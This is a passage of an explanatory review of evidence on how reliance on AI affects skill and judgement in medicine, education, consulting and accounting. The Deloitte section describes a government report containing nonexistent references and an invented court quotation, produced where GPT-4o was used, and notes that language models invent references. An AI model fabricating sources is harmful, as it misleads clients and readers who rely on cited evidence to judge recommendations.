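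The speed of the decline also suggests that the doctors were making less effort rather than losing skill. In the second period, the 19 doctors did 734 diagnostic colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 each, excluding screening and the first 100 examinations at each clinic. They did almost as many without AI. A doctor with decades of experience who still practises several times a week is unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma, but her habits could change much faster.

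Two laboratory studies that Budzyń and colleagues cite show how such a habit might begin. In one, people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when the software was on. In the other, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from software. Neither study shows that people who have used the software for weeks keep searching less when they know it is off. This is plausible, but the Polish data don't include eye movements or examination times that could be used to test it.

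Less effort could still lead to a loss of ability. A doctor who stops searching the edges of the screen gets less practice at finding things there, and after several years she may no longer be good at it even when she tries. None of the three studies could detect such a loss. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI throughout, and the Norwegian doctors did an average of only 134 with AI before they stopped using it. Like the Swedish breast-screening trial, these studies provide little evidence about clinics that use AI for every patient.

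Beginners could fare differently, since they have fewer established habits to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies.

### Evidence from other specialties

Very little measured evidence exists outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched for studies of AI and clinical reasoning across medicine and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one, the Polish study. One disputed result is not enough to support the claim, in the subtitle of Lenharo's article, that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians".

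The most detailed account from another specialty is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of how staff at a North American hospital system used AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The software drafts a plan, which staff can adjust. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists, who specialise in drawing up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and ran 52 sessions in which people described their thinking as they worked.

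By the hospital's own measures, the software made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some of the staff began to worry. "My intuition is rusting," said one senior oncologist, who used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan and now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

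Not everyone described a decline. Another senior oncologist said he ignored the software's plan in difficult cases with unusual anatomy, because it did not account for the patient's circumstances. Staff like him still practised on the cases where their judgement mattered most. Ehsan and colleagues thought less experienced staff were more at risk, because they sometimes trusted the software even in complex cases.

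These interviews are weaker evidence than a measured detection rate. People can misjudge their own skill, and a year of discussing how AI might be affecting them could have made participants more likely to notice signs of decline or to mistake ordinary doubts for lost skill. The researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI and reported that it took them longer than it used to. But this was an informal workshop exercise, without the before-and-after measurement used in the colonoscopy studies.

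The researchers' own observations deserve more weight. One dosimetrist normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's version. She said she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering because the AI was fast and its plans were decent. The quality of the plans stayed within acceptable limits. As in Poland, this is a change in effort that could lead to a loss of skill if it continued long enough.

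Another dosimetrist said that she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the hospital took the software away, because she had become slower at planning by hand. She may well have, but faster planning had also allowed the hospital to treat more patients, so even a dosimetrist who had lost no speed might have been unable to keep up.

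## What do conversational assistants do to learning and independent thinking?

In controlled experiments, people who had been using a conversational assistant did worse without it than people who had never had one, and people who used one to study something new learned less. The harm was greatest among those who used it mainly to get answers. The evidence that assistants make people think less critically in general is much weaker. Very few studies have tested whether medical trainees learn less when they use assistants, and some small studies suggest that AI feedback can teach them.

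Conversational assistants might make people give up sooner, learn less or think less critically, and these are three separate claims. Suppose a resident uses an assistant all morning and then loses access to it. She may do badly on the next case because she has got used to quick answers and gives up sooner, but she may be back to normal the following day. If she also learned less from the morning's cases, she will still lack that knowledge next month unless she picks it up some other way. If the assistant has made her a less critical thinker, her judgement will be worse even on questions she never asked it.

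### Minutes after losing the assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens immediately after people lose an AI assistant. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave both groups three more problems to solve without help. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not reduce their pay, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

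| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after using AI / never had AI | Skipped: after using AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, since people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In the repeat, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

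Some of the remaining gap may come from missed practice. People without AI had worked through 11 fraction problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong, while many of those with AI had copied the answers. Five reading questions are unlikely to teach anyone much, so the 13-point gap in reading is better evidence that people who had used AI were trying less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not learn what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation.

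The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the drop might have disappeared within the hour. Participants also had little reason to persist with a hard fraction problem, whereas a doctor with a patient waiting has a strong one. The experiments are good evidence that performance falls just after an assistant is removed, but they do not show that anyone lost a skill.

### Learning something new

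In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less while an assistant helps them. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request, and the other half had documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the others about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The paper describes the difference as 17%, but it was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 programmers without it did not.

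The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them what those errors look like. This matters for dependence because people need the same skill to check an AI system's work.

Shen and Tamkin's paper is too narrow to prove that AI makes users slower and dumber. The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complained that people were treating it as proof. The study covers one library, Trio, and about an hour's work, with a quiz straight afterwards. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. Shen and Tamkin also told them to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged copying. A developer learning at her own pace might use the same assistant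 differently.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes a trial in a Turkish high school that was larger and closer to ordinary learning. In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one but scored 17% worse on a later test of the same topic, KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports.

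A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the chatbot was helping. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also overly optimistic about their learning.

In other studies, people gained nothing lasting from AI but did not clearly lose anything. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing on tasks such as performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote the next piece alone. They may still have written as well as before. The Turkish result is worse, because students who practised with the chatbot ended up behind those who practised without it.

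### Getting answers or getting help

The Turkish trial also had a third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers. These students solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI but did about as well on the test. The hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they produced no detectable extra learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch".

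Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let people decide how to use the assistant. In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and sorted most of those with AI into six patterns.

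| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
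| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The programmers who repeatedly asked the assistant to find errors spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least, so spending more time was not enough to ensure learning. Those who asked only about concepts scored about the same as programmers without AI. The 86% average is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

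These differences may partly reflect who chose each approach. A curious programmer is more likely to ask why the code works, and would probably have learned more without an assistant too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, the 12% who had the assistant but said they did not use it later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% among people who never had one. Neither group had used AI, so the assistant cannot explain the gap. All the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but its three easy problems could have missed differences in ability or determination.

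The Turkish trial avoids this problem because the researchers decided which students got which chatbot. It is the best evidence that withholding answers protects learning. The other two studies are consistent with it, but their results probably overstate how much a person would gain by switching from asking for answers to asking for hints.

### Critical thinking in general

The broader claim that AI weakens critical thinking rests mainly on surveys. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, knowledge workers reported how much critical thinking they had put into particular tasks, not how well they can think. A manager who skims an AI summary of a routine report may still be able to examine the next one critically.

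Another 2025 survey, by Gerlich, found that heavier users of AI had lower critical-thinking scores. But the survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show whether using AI lowered the scores or people who find critical thinking difficult use AI more.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues. Fifty-four adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, using a language model, a search engine or neither, while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brains' electrical activity. Those who used the model were worse at quoting from their essays immediately afterwards and showed lower connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked.

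Both results would be expected of people who did less of the writing. People have less reason to remember sentences they did not compose, and lower brain activity during an easier task does not mean that the brain can do less. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to test people after taking the model away, and only 18 people took part in the session in which participants switched conditions. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the study does not establish permanent brain damage and that irreversible decline remains an open question.

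Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, followed AI use at a German university institute for six months, surveying 21, then 36, then 23 volunteers. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Accuracy was 95% on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest, which the study describes as a decline, but this is a difference between problems and not a change over time. The group of volunteers changed between surveys and there was no comparison group without AI, so the study is evidence of how quickly people adopted AI but not of how it affected their abilities.

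On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed they had the right answer was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who did. The two shares may describe different groups, because the survey asked only people who had used ChatGPT whether they thought the solution was correct, while the accuracy figure may include everyone.

Even a sound measure of overconfidence would not establish a loss of skill, because a person may have been just as overconfident before she started using AI. People often judge themselves badly without it. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. A person's confidence can also fall while her ability stays the same, perhaps because the assistant's polished answers make her own look clumsy, or stay the same while her ability declines.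 To show a loss of skill, researchers need to test people without the assistant before and after a period of use, and compare any change with that of similar people who did not use it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, a review, describes medical students who felt more confident about scanning the heart after a training session with AI guidance. The review notes that this does not show they had become more competent.

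### Never-skilling in medical training

In *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse*, the physician Bedard writes that AI improves her own work but that she worries about its effect on trainees. Both can be true, because an experienced doctor can check the assistant's answer against what she already knows, while a trainee may not know enough to do so.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the example of a resident planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Ordinarily, she interprets the images, examines the patient and proposes a plan, and a senior surgeon then challenges her reasoning. If an AI system classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it before she starts, she may become very good at checking answers without learning to produce them. This never-skilling would be easy to miss because her plans would look fine as long as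 she had the system.

Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports experts' concerns that students will rely on AI too much. Cottingham writes that these students may fail to develop clinical reasoning, may not learn when to check an AI's output rather than trust it, and may stop noticing when they are unsure. A student with all three problems would struggle to notice that anything was wrong.

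Never-skilling in clinical trainees is so far mostly a prediction. Ke and colleagues set out the case for expecting it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, cautions that direct causal evidence in trainees is still lacking. The prediction is plausible because experiments on programmers and schoolchildren show that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it. But a resident spends years on the wards, sees many patients with the same condition and answers senior doctors' questions. Any of these could make up for what she fails to learn from one case.

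Many trainees use AI without much guidance. In a survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 85.5% of doctors in postgraduate training used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, but 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that they had learned to use AI by trial and error. Some saw a risk that easy access to it would hide gaps in supervision. If a trainee who cannot find a senior doctor asks the assistant instead, her hospital may never notice the lack of supervision.

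Keeping trainees from using AI may also be difficult. In an early pilot of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI had used it. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. A medical school that bans AI from an assignment therefore can't assume that students did the work without it.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, discuss a study by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students, who used AI tools under supervision during 12 months of hospital placements. Students who engaged more with AI later had higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical-thinking scores. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, described earlier, however, even correct explanations did not significantly help.

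Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision could explain the difference, or that Xin's students learned by working actively through real cases. Both explanations are reasonable, but the two studies may not conflict, because Xin's students rated their own critical thinking while Teng's answered questions with right and wrong answers. Keen students might also use AI more and become better thinkers for reasons unrelated to AI.

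The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no clear loss of skill among less experienced doctors. But those doctors were not complete beginners, and finding polyps on a screen is a different skill from working out a diagnosis.

Researchers also disagree about when trainees should start using AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* argues that medical schools should perhaps restrict students' access to it in clinical care until they have basic competence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* discusses a finding from education research that guidance helps beginners most and can hinder them once they know more, which might suggest offering AI early and withdrawing it later. The two positions are compatible if AI first teaches trainees and later gives them answers. The second paper also points out that an experienced doctor can be a beginner when she meets an unfamiliar condition, so the risk of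 never-skilling does not end with training.

### AI feedback as teaching

AI can also comment on a student's finished work. In *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students*, a randomised trial, students took medical histories from patients simulated by AI, and one group also received feedback from ChatGPT. After four cases, that group averaged 3.60 for clinical decision-making, compared with 3.02 for the group without feedback. The trial was small and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so it needs repeating. Still, the students had to decide for themselves what to ask each patient, and the feedback came afterwards.

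*AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* found signs of a larger benefit, one that carried over to an ordinary exam. Students practised on a robot playing a patient and attended seminars led by experts. Those who also received AI feedback did better in a later practical exam, particularly at taking a patient's history. The researchers did not assign students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

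AI may be able to do some of the work of a human teacher in radiology too. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a study of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound scans. Those who trained with diagnostic software averaged 52 on a test afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. This suggests that training with software can be better than studying alone, which may be the more realistic comparison in a busy hospital. The study had too few residents to show that software teaches as well as an expert.

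Other results show only that students do better while they have AI. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. That is an unusually good result for people working with AI, but it doesn't show how much, if anything, the students learned from the model. Measuring that would require testing them later without it.

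*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* tested a chatbot built around a pathology course. Forty-four second-year students prepared for discussions with and without it. Teachers rated both their preparation and their contributions to the discussion higher when they had used the chatbot, but a delayed test showed no significant difference in what they remembered. Of the 26 students who left comments, 16 said that preparing with the chatbot took longer. The extra time may partly explain the better preparation if students spent it working through the material, but it also gives tired students a reason to ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer instead.

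## What happens when business analysts and managers rely on AI?

People in business who rely on AI often work faster and better, but they also accept wrong answers that they would probably have avoided on their own. In an experiment with 758 consultants, those with GPT-4 did better on a set of product-development tasks but clearly worse on a case where the model missed a clue. The best evidence of lost skill comes from accountants who struggled to do part of their job after their employer withdrew a program they had used for seven years. Errors are often harder to notice in business than in medicine, because the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

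Use of AI at work is growing, but general surveys of workers are of little use for understanding analysts. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 Pew Research Center report in which 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The figure covers all occupations and any kind of use, so a worker who tidies up emails with AI counts the same as one who forecasts revenue with it.

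### One question, from sales data to board paper

Suppose the board of a furniture retailer wants to know why sales in its northern region fell by 8% last quarter. The region has 20 shops, and each sold £100,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Last quarter, two shops were shut for refurbishment and the other 18 sold £102,000 each. Total sales fell from £2 million to £1.836 million, even though every open shop sold more than it had a year earlier.

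An analyst working without AI would probably build the comparison shop by shop, see two rows of zeros and ring the regional manager. A manager using AI can type the question into an assistant, pass the figures to forecasting software and have a draft paper within the hour.

| Step | What the analyst had to decide | What the AI might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the figures | Which shops and dates make a fair comparison | A chart of regional totals |
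| Explain the fall | Whether to ask people who know the shops | A paragraph blaming weak consumer demand |
| Forecast next quarter | Whether past figures are a sound basis | A line that continues downwards |
| Recommend an action | Whether the evidence justifies it | A proposal to cut stock in the north |

The manager still reads the draft and signs it off. If she checks the arithmetic, she will find that the 8% is correct. She has to ask whether all the shops were open to find the mistake, and nothing in the draft suggests that question. She is in much the same position as a radiologist looking for a tumour that the software has not marked.

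An analyst in a hurry might also have compared only the totals, and an assistant with access to the shops' opening dates might spot the closures sooner than she would. The risk arises when a company removes the step where someone had to look at individual shops and doesn't give that job to anyone else.

### The consultants and the misleading case

The best-known experiment on AI in business, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, included a problem much like the retailer's. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some of the work involved developing and launching a new product. The rest was a brand-strategy case in which the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview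 notes. The researchers designed this case to be too hard for GPT-4 to solve reliably.

On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews.

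In its own account, BCG describes performance on the brand case as 23% worse with AI, which is a relative fall. The two AI groups together averaged roughly 65%, about 19 percentage points below the group without AI.

Unlike several of the medical experiments, this one had a group that worked without AI, so it can show how much harm the wrong advice did. Most consultants could solve the case unaided. Of those who would have solved it unaided, at least one in six got it wrong when they had GPT-4, and nearly three in ten when they also had the introduction. The introduction lasted about 30 minutes and covered the model's limitations as well as how to write prompts. McGlauflin (2023) reports that it made people overconfident. A firm therefore can't assume that a short course on AI will make its staff more careful.

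Telling the consultants to question everything GPT-4 wrote might not have helped either, because BCG found that people did best on creative tasks when they did not try to edit its output. Accepting what the model wrote improved their work on one task and made it worse on another, and they had no obvious sign of which kind of task they were doing.

Consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31% on the product work, compared with 11% for those in the upper half. Firms therefore have good reason to give AI to their weaker and less experienced staff. But junior staff also have the most to learn, and the experiment did not test whether using AI changed how well consultants worked without it afterwards.

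The results appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, but they apply to GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, written and graded by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The graders, who did not know which work came from AI, rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the share for the previous year's models.

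Unlike the consultant experiment, GDPval tested AI working alone, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. Still, it suggests that a current model may no longer get the brand case wrong. If so, a new experiment would need a different problem that the model gets wrong. Such problems become rarer and harder for a consultant to recognise in advance as models improve.

### Forecasting a share price

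A careful person could work out the right answer to the consultants' case, but managers also use AI for forecasts, where nobody can know the answer in advance. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia. Each participant predicted the price a month ahead. Half then discussed the question with one another and half consulted ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their prediction.

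The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. The article suggests that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers made people overconfident.

The shift towards optimism is a more reliable finding than the one about accuracy, which depends on how a single share happened to perform. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, notes that the researchers chose Nvidia because its role in AI had driven its price up so much. If the price had kept rising fast enough, the same optimism would have made the ChatGPT users look like the better forecasters.

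The experiment also compared two different ways of getting advice. Executives in a group disagree with each other, and hearing a colleague's lower forecast is a good reason to moderate one's own, while someone using ChatGPT alone gets no second opinion unless she asks for one. The results support talking to colleagues before settling on a forecast, but they don't show what would happen if a group discussed ChatGPT's answer.

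AI has done better at narrower forecasting work. In a 2023 study by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang of the University of Florida, ChatGPT read news headlines about companies and judged what they meant for the share price. Fortune (2023) reported that it outperformed existing methods of analysing such news. This result is compatible with the study of executives because the tasks differed. Lopez-Lira and Tang gave the model a small, repeated task whose results they could add up over many headlines, and their study didn't involve executives revising their opinions after reading its answers. The executives in the other study asked an open question about one company and had to decide how much weight to give the reply. An investor who copied the headline method today might gain less, since many others can now use the same models.

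### The accountants who lost a skill

None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see whether skill faded. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm where it apparently did, an accounting company in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, given the pseudonym AccComp. This seems to be the case that Lenharo recounted, although Lenharo said the staff used the program for more than a decade and the paper says seven years.

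The work concerned fixed assets, which are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its useful life, a process called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the accounting rules and the tax rules can give different amounts of depreciation for the same asset. Someone has to track the difference from year to year, or the client's books gradually become inaccurate and the cause becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

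Until 2008, AccComp's staff did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the paper calls FAMSyst. Accountants entered each asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program did the calculations, produced a report laid out like the official tax form, and drafted answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated the program quickly whenever the law changed.

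AccComp took some precautions. The program could display the logic behind its calculations, the vendor offered training, and the firm appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend courses and teach the others. But the reports were almost always right, and the accountants lost interest in how the program produced them. They seldom opened the explanations and stopped examining the reports, although they remained legally responsible for them. Amy, one of the accountants (all names are pseudonyms), recalled that her attention often wandered during the internal training. Her colleague Mary pasted the program's suggested replies into her answers to the tax office.

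In 2015, senior managers decided to replace the firm's separate programs with a single system. They did not realise how much of the fixed-asset work the old program had been doing, and the new system had no functions for it. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy about the decision, soon left and took much of the remaining expertise with them.

Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old program had recorded them automatically, and Amy said the staff had not known that it needed doing. AccComp had to call in the vendor's consultants to trace the differences and correct the reports, and a client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

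The accountants then had to relearn the work. They studied old client files and the program's manual, took its spreadsheets apart to see how it had calculated depreciation, read the tax rules and consulted colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory, having previously only encouraged them. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. AccComp later began to automate some repetitive steps again, but expected staff to understand what the software was doing.

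### How strong is the case?

The researchers conducted 25 interviews between 2016 and 2020 with 16 people, including staff at the vendor and an expert from the national accounting association. They set out to study automation in general and came across the loss of skill by accident, when three experienced accountants said they were struggling. The case cannot show how often firms lose skills this way, because a firm that had lost its software without trouble would not have led to such a paper.

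Nobody had tested the accountants before 2008 either. Amy and Mary had joined the department at about the time the program arrived and never learned the work as deeply as Sue, an older colleague, so their problem was at least partly never-skilling. Some of the misery after the change must also have come from the extra manual work, which would have slowed even an expert.

Extra work does not explain the missing depreciation entries very well, though. An accountant who knows a step is necessary but has no time for it can ask for help or warn the client. These accountants did not know the step existed, which is good evidence of dependence. This evidence is stronger than the radiotherapy planners' reports of feeling rusty, because the tax office and the clients found errors.

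However, for seven years the program produced accurate reports and freed staff for other work. Rinta-Kahila (2024) writes that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right that the firm benefited overall, but the paper does not compare the hours saved with the cost of the errors and retraining. The managers could have prevented much of the damage by finding out what the program did before they removed it.

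### A cycle that hides itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a pattern from management theory called "shifting the burden", in which relying on a quick fix weakens the lasting solution. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping more feels better today but stays short of sleep and needs more coffee tomorrow.

The staff at AccComp could also handle difficult accounting work in two ways. They could become better at it, which takes effort and helps slowly, or leave it to the program, which helped immediately. Because the program worked, they stopped thinking about what the task involved, whether their knowledge was up to date and whether the output was correct. Their skill then faded, which made the program still more attractive because doing the work by hand would have been harder than before. They did not notice these changes while the program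 was running.

A second cycle involved the managers. Because the program made the department more productive, the managers saw no reason to insist on training or test anyone's knowledge, which gave the accountants even less reason to maintain it. The program's explanations may have added to the problem, because the staff were reassured that they could look up the reasoning when they needed it and so rarely did.

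In this model, heavy use of software does not by itself cause the loss of skill. People can hand over most of a task and still examine the results closely, though this takes up some of the time the software saves. Practising accountants who reviewed the model thought it fitted their work. Their agreement makes the model plausible, but it doesn't show that each step in the cycle causes the next.

In 1998, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which concerns how auditors and other professionals come to depend on the software they use to make judgements. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarise it, heavy reliance tends to develop when the task is complex and users know the system well and find that it suits how they think. The software then takes over the detailed work through which people acquire and maintain expertise. Even highly experienced auditors can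 lose skill as a result, and beginners may not develop it.

AccComp met all three conditions. The tax rules were complicated, the staff had used the program for years, and its reports looked exactly like the forms they already knew. In the mammography experiments, more experienced radiologists were less likely to follow wrong advice. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the experiments tested people over a few dozen cases, while the theory concerns the effects of years of use. Experts who initially resist bad advice may still lose some of that resistance over time.

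A survey of 403 people who write for a living gives some support to the link between finding AI helpful and practising less (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026, *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*). Those who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction but did less to maintain their skills. Those who saw it mainly as a rival did more to maintain their skills but were less satisfied. People who felt strongly both ways reported high productivity and also kept practising. The survey asked about habits at a single point in time, so it cannot show that anyone's writing got worse.

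It is uncertain how far the accounting case applies to newer AI. Researchers who spoke to Athow (2025) warn that skills will erode as companies automate more knowledge work. But language models make more mistakes than AccComp's program, which hardly ever made any. Frequent mistakes could keep an analyst alert, but they could also do more damage if she has already stopped checking, since a plausible paragraph about weak demand is harder to test than a depreciation figure.

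### A government report with invented references

People sometimes fail to check even what is easy to check. In 2025, the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

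Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. This did not establish that the model had produced the false references, although language models are known to invent references. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

At three minutes each, a junior consultant could look up 100 references in five hours, and would not need expert judgement to find that a book does not exist. The failure to catch the false references is therefore little evidence of lost skill. Several people at Deloitte and in the department presumably read the report before it came out, and each may have assumed that somebody else had checked the sources.

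The department's defence is partly reasonable, because a recommendation can be sound even if a footnote is false. But a client usually cannot test a consultant's recommendations when the report arrives, and has to judge them partly by the evidence cited. False references remove one of the few checks it has.

### When the answer comes late

The errors in these cases took very different lengths of time to discover. Rudge could show that a reference was false as soon as he looked for it. The executives' forecasts could be checked against Nvidia's share price within a month, which is unusually quick for a business forecast. AccComp's accountants learned of their mistake after some months, and only because the tax office and clients compared the figures. A biopsy can answer many of a doctor's questions, but a company that chooses one strategy never sees what another would have earned.

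Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. If the furniture retailer cuts stock in the north, its shops there will have less to sell, so sales may well fall and the board will then think the AI was right about weak demand. The physicians who followed the labels in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues faced a similar problem. The retailer could avoid this mistake by leaving stock unchanged in half of the northern shops, but few boards would think to do so unless they already doubted the explanation.

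Over-reliance is hard to measure when nobody knows whether the AI system was wrong. An outside reviewer can still check whether the sales figures being compared are comparable and whether the sources exist. A good business result is weak evidence that the analysis was sound, because a company can have a good year after a poor analysis.

A wrong explanation can also outlast the decision it led to. Next year's analyst may find "weak demand in the north" in an old board paper, or an AI assistant may retrieve it as background, with little reason for either to question it. Holweg and Davenport argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that companies that adopt AI without quality controls degrade the information they use to make decisions. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* points out that no controlled study has tested this idea, and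 that a survey behind the wider debate relies on workers' own estimates of time lost redoing poor work. The argument is plausible for a firm like the retailer, because nothing in the following year's figures would expose the original mistake.

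## What happens when the system fails, drifts or is used by everyone?

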